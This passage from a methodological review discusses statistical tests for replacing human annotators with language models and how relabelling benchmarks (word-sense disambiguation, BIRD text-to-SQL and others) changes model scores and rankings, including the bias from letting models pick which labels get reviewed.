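None of these comparisons says how good a model must be before it can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes or no answer. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test removes one rater at a time and compares that rater and the model with everyone else:

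1. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and do the same for the removed rater's label.
2. Find the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the removed rater, and the share on which the rater matches at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects the lower cost of using a model, and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
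4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The margin lets a model pass even if it is worse than the people it would replace. Suppose an expert matches the others better than the model does on 25% of items, the model does better on 10%, and they tie on the rest. The difference of 0.15 is within the margin for experts, so the model can win with enough items.

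The average share from step 2 also serves as a score for comparing models. It measures how often a model does at least as well as a person, but not by how much, so it can give odd results. On SummEval, a small Mistral model correlated only 0.12 with the experts, against 0.54 for GPT-4o, yet its average share was higher (0.62 against 0.48). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some ratings being much more common than others.

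On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six language models tested passed with some form of prompt, but success depended on the details of the task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but had difficulty with shape. Models are also less likely to pass when raters disagree, because it becomes harder to show that anyone matches the group better. With plain correlations, noisy raters instead make human performance easier to beat.

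The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include all three creators of the original test, removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their version repeatedly samples items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, a loss of agreement greater than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha).

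In simulations with known correct answers and 200 items, the new test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. It did better than the original test in these simulations. Omar and colleagues also checked it on a real set of images with reliable labels. It accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

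They then tested 18 recent models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95. On a dataset about loneliness, the three human raters had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with the best model reduced it to 0.61.

The margin grows with human disagreement, so a useless model can pass the test if people hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is under 0.2. A model can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a smaller group with different views. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately on each group's labels if the aim is to represent both groups.

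## Relabelling the test set and scoring the models again

The corrections for random error estimate how many labels are wrong, but not which ones, so they leave the ranking on a shared test set unchanged even if the errors have helped some models and hurt others. Relabelling identifies the wrong labels. Experts judge doubtful items without seeing the old label, a fixed rule turns their judgements into a new label, and evaluators rescore the models' stored answers. Because the answers stay the same, any change in a score comes from the labels.

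### Why label errors matter more for better models

A wrong label costs a model a point only when the model answers correctly. As models improve, they lose more points this way while making fewer real mistakes. Suppose 4% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random:

| True accuracy of the model | Counted mistakes per 1,000 items | Correct answers among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
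| 80% | 224 | 32 | 14% |
| 90% | 132 | 36 | 27% |
| 96% | 77 | 38 | 50% |
| 99% | 49 | 40 | 80% |

Once the model errs less often than the labels, most of its counted mistakes are correct answers.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. In word-sense disambiguation, a system picks the intended meaning of a word in a sentence from a dictionary's list of senses. On a test set of 4,861 words, GPT-5.5 was marked wrong on about 400. After experts corrected some of the labels, 190 of those answers turned out to be correct. ConSeC, an older and less accurate system, was marked wrong on about 770 words, and 113 of those answers were correct under the new labels.

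Northcutt and colleagues, who estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong, flagged likely errors with an algorithm and had people check them. They showed that such errors can reorder a ranking of models. In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) used disagreement between models to choose difficult TACRED items for trained annotators to review, and another team later relabelled the whole set. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) had experts re-annotate MMLU questions to produce a corrected set, MMLU-Redux, and found enough errors to change how language models ranked. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum and colleagues (2025) used several language models together to flag likely errors, and human corrections changed the measured performance.

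### Finding the suspicious labels

Reviewing every item is usually too expensive, so evaluators look for labels that differ from models' answers. Philippov and colleagues had eight variants of GPT-5.5 answer each item and flagged it when at least six answers differed from the label. This flagged 363 of the 4,917 items. A threshold of five would have flagged 59 more, and a threshold of one would have flagged 867 in total.

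A plain count of dissenting models works less well when the models vary in ability, because weak models dispute many correct labels. Land and Bikel dealt with this through item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of questions together. In their version, the probability that a model matches the label of an item is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

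Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The floor, c, is roughly the chance of matching the label by guessing, and the ceiling, d, is the probability that an extremely able model matches it. The strongest models do best on a hard item with a correct label, where the ceiling is near 1, but on a mislabelled item stronger models match the label less often than weaker ones do.

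The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability from items on which better models generally do better.
2. Keep those abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, the curve falls from c towards zero as ability rises.
3. Flag the item if the falling curve fits the models' answers better, and rank the flagged items by how much better it fits.

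Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 19,164 items from seven benchmarks, and it flagged 874 items. They found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Leaving subjective items aside, 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged items were mislabelled. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, came close at 91.5%. Counting all models equally gave only 73.5%, so most of the improvement comes from giving strong models more weight.

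The rate of mislabelled and subjective items among the unflagged items was low, at three per cent, but three per cent of about 18,300 is roughly 550 items that the method missed. It flagged about 710, so it found only a little over half of the total.

The verdicts behind these percentages came from GPT-5.4, not people. It judged each item after reading arguments from models that agreed with the label and models that disagreed. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but any error it shared with the panel would still count as a correct label. Land and Bikel checked only the most strongly flagged items by hand, and found that GPT-5.4 correctly identified many errors but sometimes accepted a label when "subjective" would have been a better verdict.

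Some of the errors are simple. One item asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The labelled answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options. Another item asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels. The original answer was 209.1 metres, but the label became 198.7 when the problem was converted to multiple choice for one benchmark. The mistake was then copied into a later benchmark.

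Other errors come from the rule that generated the labels. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a good answer that has been shortened to a flawed long one, but the shortening made some good answers useless. For one programming task, the answer labelled better only restated the task in a sentence, while the other contained working code. The method flagged 32% of the fitted items in the hardest group of chat questions.

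False alarms are most likely on difficult questions with a tempting wrong option. Weak models guess at random on these questions while stronger ones choose the same wrong answer, and a mislabelled item produces the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts, the method flagged 6 of 165 items. Precision also falls when fewer models are used. Among the 100 most suspicious items, it was 98% with all 114 models and 71% with seven.

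The method cannot use items on which every model gives the same answer, because those items provide no information about ability. Land and Bikel therefore separately inspected the 27 items on which every generative model's answer differed from the label. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be subjective, so an evaluator who relies on the fitted curves should add such items to the review by hand.

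### How three lexicographers reviewed the word senses

Philippov and colleagues examined labels that had already been corrected once. Maru and colleagues (2022) had revised an older test set for *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, so the errors in it were ones that a competent review had missed or introduced. The labels are word senses from WordNet, a large English dictionary database that draws very fine distinctions between meanings.

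Three professional lexicographers, one of them a co-author of the study, each judged the 363 flagged items. They saw each word in context with all its possible senses, and either picked the best one or said they could not answer. They did not see the old label, the models' choices or one another's answers.

The website gave reviewers some cues. To make long lists easier to read, it highlighted senses that an earlier annotation or the flagging systems had identified as plausible, without showing which source each came from. The instructions warned that the right answer might not be highlighted. Nobody tested whether the highlighting influenced the reviewers' choices. Doing so would require a second review without highlighting.

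A rule fixed in advance decided each item:

| Result of the three judgements | Items | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose the same sense | 124 | Keep, with that sense as the label |
| Two chose the same sense | 183 | Keep, with that sense as the label |
| At least two could not answer | 27 | Remove |
| No two agreed on a sense | 29 | Remove |

Of the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test set, 211 received new labels and 96 kept their old ones, which the lexicographers had confirmed. Another 56 items were removed. The 4,554 unreviewed items kept their 2022 labels.

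Many corrections are easy to accept. In a sentence about companies that won stakes in "two of the 10 auctioned fields", the old label for "fields" was enclosed farmland, and the new one is an area with something valuable underground, in this case oil. Removed items often had no good answer. One sentence expressed a wish that political leaders were "mute", meaning silent by choice, but the only available sense was an inability to speak because of hereditary deafness.

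### How the scores and ranks changed

Philippov and colleagues scored each system's stored answers on the same 4,861 items against three sets of labels. The table gives each system's rank out of eleven in brackets.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 (3) | 91.8 (3) | 95.6 (1) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 (2) | 91.9 (2) | 95.2 (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 (4) | 92.1 (1) | 94.9 (3) |
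| GPT-5 mini | 82.2 (5) | 88.1 (4) | 90.7 (4) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8 (6=) | 87.2 (5) | 89.4 (5) |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 (1) | 86.1 (6) | 85.2 (6) |
| ConSeC | 81.8 (6=) | 84.2 (7) | 84.9 (7) |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 (10) | 81.0 (8) | 82.7 (8) |
| ESCHER | 77.7 (8) | 80.8 (9) | 81.4 (9) |
| BEM | 76.6 (9) | 79.3 (10) | 79.7 (10) |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9 (11) | 61.3 (11) | 61.6 (11) |

SANDWiCH, a supervised system built for this task, beat every language model on the original labels but came sixth on the 2022 labels. Its score fell with each correction because it had matched more of the discarded labels than of their replacements. The largest language models gained about ten points. The 2026 corrections changed the order of only the top three.

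Random label errors would have narrowed the gaps between systems without favouring either type. The supervised systems probably gained so little because they had learned some of the same errors from their training data. A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5.5 relabelled SemCor, the corpus on which BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC learn word senses, and its labels differed from 21% of the 226,036 originals. Philippov and colleagues then retrained the three systems on the new labels and changed nothing else.

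The score of a version of ConSeC trained only on SemCor rose from 81.6 to 84.1 on the original test labels, from 82.3 to 87.6 on the 2022 labels and from 83.3 to 90.7 on the 2026 labels. GPT-5.5 influenced both the training labels and the 2026 test labels, so the gain on the 2026 labels may overstate the improvement. The gains on the other two sets are more trustworthy because GPT-5.5 had no part in those test labels.

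WordNet usually lists a word's most common sense first. After retraining, the three systems improved by 12 to 18 points on words used in other senses and lost between 0.5 and 3.3 points on words used in the first sense, measured against the two older sets of test labels. The original SemCor labels had apparently favoured the first sense too often, and systems trained on them had learned to do the same. Test labels with the same bias would have inflated these systems' scores.

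### When experts disagree about the new label

Relabelling gives a clear answer only if experts agree. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.537. These items were chosen because they were hard, so agreement on the whole test set would be higher.

The best models scored only 65% to 68% on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test set. But 183 of those labels were decided by a two-to-one vote, and lexicographers on average matched the final label on only 80% of the items, even though their own votes counted towards it. A fairer comparison uses agreement with individual lexicographers. Kappa was 0.60 between pairs of lexicographers and 0.55 between models and lexicographers, a small but statistically significant difference.

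Many of the disagreements concern senses that few readers would separate. In a court ruling that found "no evidence the jury was driven by passion", two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one chose the legal sense. Philippov and colleagues merged such senses into broader concepts and scored the same answers again. Fleiss' kappa rose to 0.740, and the best models' accuracy on the hard items rose to about 87%. Those models' accuracy on the full test set was 98.6% to 98.7%.

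Merging senses can never lower accuracy, so part of the rise is automatic. To measure this part, the team merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. Accuracy on the hard items rose by 9 to 10 points on average, compared with 19 to 22 points for the real groups. The real groups therefore capture distinctions that people and models confuse. The team's company had developed them for its language-learning product, but three public groupings also raised accuracy on the hard items, to between 78% and 81%. With any of the four groupings, models agreed with lexicographers about as well as lexicographers agreed with each other, and no remaining difference was statistically significant.

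Relabelling changes scores by fewer points when the senses are broader, but it removes a similar share of the apparent mistakes. GPT-5.5 gained 10.2 points with fine senses and 4.0 with broad ones when the 2026 labels replaced the original ones. In both cases, roughly 70% to 75% of its apparent mistakes disappeared.

### Masking and inflation in database questions

A label error can lead evaluators to reject one system's correct answer and accept another's wrong answer on the same item. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found examples in BIRD, a benchmark for systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. Evaluators run a system's query and count it as correct if it returns the same result as the gold query.

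To find errors in a 498-item subset of BIRD, Jin and Zhu built an AI agent that tested each gold query on the database and reported any problems. It flagged 274 items, and after human review the team confirmed errors in 228 of them (83%). Adding the results of an earlier human audit and a search for similar mistakes brought the total to 263 items, or 52.8% of the subset. Some of these items have an ambiguous question rather than simply a wrong answer. The agent found 138 of the 161 errors that people had reported in the earlier audit, which gives a rare measure of how many errors a flagging method misses.

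Researchers drew 100 random items from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and tested 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems improved and four got worse, with relative changes in score ranging from −7% to +31%. Ranks moved by five places on average and by up to nine. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. GSR's score improved slightly, but it dropped from fourth to thirteenth because other systems improved more.

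On three items, the correction took a point from one system, SFT CodeS-15B, and gave one to another, CHESS. In two of them, the annotator had left out the keyword DISTINCT, so the original gold query counted duplicate entries. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake, while CHESS had written the query correctly. On average, corrections changed 16.4 of a system's answers from wrong to right and only 8.0 from right to wrong.

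Not all of these changes come from the labels, because Jin and Zhu also rewrote unclear questions, revised background information and changed some of the data before running the systems again. SFT CodeS-15B had the largest relative drop, from 56% to 52%. It gained six items and lost three where only the gold query had changed, but gained three and lost ten where the question or background information had changed as well. The rewritten questions may have been harder for it, so its 7% relative drop does not isolate the inflation caused by wrong labels.

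The choice of what to correct also affects the ranking. The ranking after correcting only the gold queries had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after all corrections, while the original ranking had a correlation of 0.32 with it. The second figure is imprecise because there are only 16 systems, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. With 100 items, each answer is worth a full percentage point, so small changes can move a system several places. The original ranking is clearly unreliable, but the corrected one is not precise enough to establish the exact order.

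### The bias from letting models choose what to review

Reviewing only the items where a model's answer differs from the label can raise that model's score but never lower it, so the review can put the model ahead of an equally good one. Suppose two models are each right on 900 of 1,000 two-class items, and 60 labels are wrong. Each model reproduces 20 of the wrong labels, with no overlap between the two sets. Both score 88%. Experts then review every item where the first model's answer differs from the label, and correct the 40 wrong labels among them. The first model's score rises to 92% because it now matches those 40 labels and still matches the 20 wrong labels that were not reviewed. The second model stays at 88%, and its correct answers on those 20 items are still marked wrong.

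Real models share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller than in this example. It may still explain GPT-5.5's first place in the word-sense study. GPT-5.5 was 0.3 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 2022 labels and 0.7 points ahead on the 2026 labels, which followed a review of items that GPT-5.5's own variants had selected. Philippov and colleagues treat the top three models as tied because no difference between them is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

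They also argue that the corrections do not favour GPT-5.5, since Claude Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5.5 on the reviewed items (68.1% against 66.1%). But the selection method would produce that result anyway, because the reviewed items include the 96 on which the lexicographers upheld the old label against GPT-5.5's variants. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 was right on about 13 of those items and Claude Fable 5 on about 32. On the 211 items with new labels, GPT-5.5 was right on at least 190 and Claude Fable 5 on at least 177.

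The advantage for GPT-5.5 would appear in the unreviewed items, because flagging removed most of the labels that GPT-5.5 disputed from that group. GPT-5.5 matches about 97.6% of the unreviewed labels, compared with 97.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 96.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the full set, it leads Claude Fable 5 by only 19 items. If ten of the unreviewed labels wrongly favoured GPT-5.5 over Claude Fable 5, correcting them would erase that lead, since each correction would take a point from GPT-5.5 and give one to Claude Fable 5.

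The same selection weakens an argument about contamination. Philippov and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the published labels should have lost points when those labels changed, whereas GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost five. But if GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label, its variants would probably not have disputed it, and the item would not have reached the lexicographers. Claude Fable 5 gained 177 and lost 17, which is better evidence because that model took no part in the flagging.

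Models outside the flagging panel provide a useful check on the main finding, and their results support it. Claude Fable 5, released after the flagging was complete, gained 3.3 points from the 2026 corrections, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.8, so the gains of the large language models are not simply GPT-5.5 agreeing with itself. Outside models can also suggest which labels to review next. Five families of models that had no part in the flagging all disagreed with 16 of the 4,554 unreviewed labels, and four of the five disagreed with 51. Having experts review those 51 would take little work and would reduce the bias towards GPT-5.5.

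A panel of models cannot reveal a labelling error that every model also makes. One reviewed item contains the phrase "180-page negotiation text". The old label and all three leading models gave "negotiation" the sense of a discussion, but the three lexicographers unanimously chose the activity of negotiating. Only a review of randomly chosen items can show how common such errors are among the labels that match the models' answers.

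In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked random items from 12 Icelandic benchmarks, but did not rescore any models. Three of the authors, who have backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics and language processing, graded the items. In their samples, they found no valid items from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, which tests choosing how a text continues, and no severely flawed items from a human-translated version of WinoGrande. In a reading test, the correct option, the country Turkey, had been translated as the Icelandic word for the bird. Because the items were selected at random and not by a model, these results do not depend on which errors models can detect.

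The studies used different safeguards:

| Study | Random items | Check with models outside the flagging | Judges unaware of the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippov and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, but with some senses highlighted |
| Jin and Zhu | Yes, with an AI agent's report on each | 16 systems, none of which did the flagging | No |
| Land and Bikel | No human review of a random sample | Repeated the flagging without GPT-5.4, the judge | No |
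| Ingimundarson and colleagues | Yes | Not needed | No |

Of the earlier projects, the TACRED review by Alt and colleagues also included a control sample. Philippov and colleagues plan to add one. If their lexicographers reviewed 300 random items from the unreviewed group and found no errors, the error rate there would be below about 1% at 95% confidence. Up to about 45 labels could still be wrong, enough to reorder the top three models but not to close the gap of more than nine points between those models and the supervised systems.
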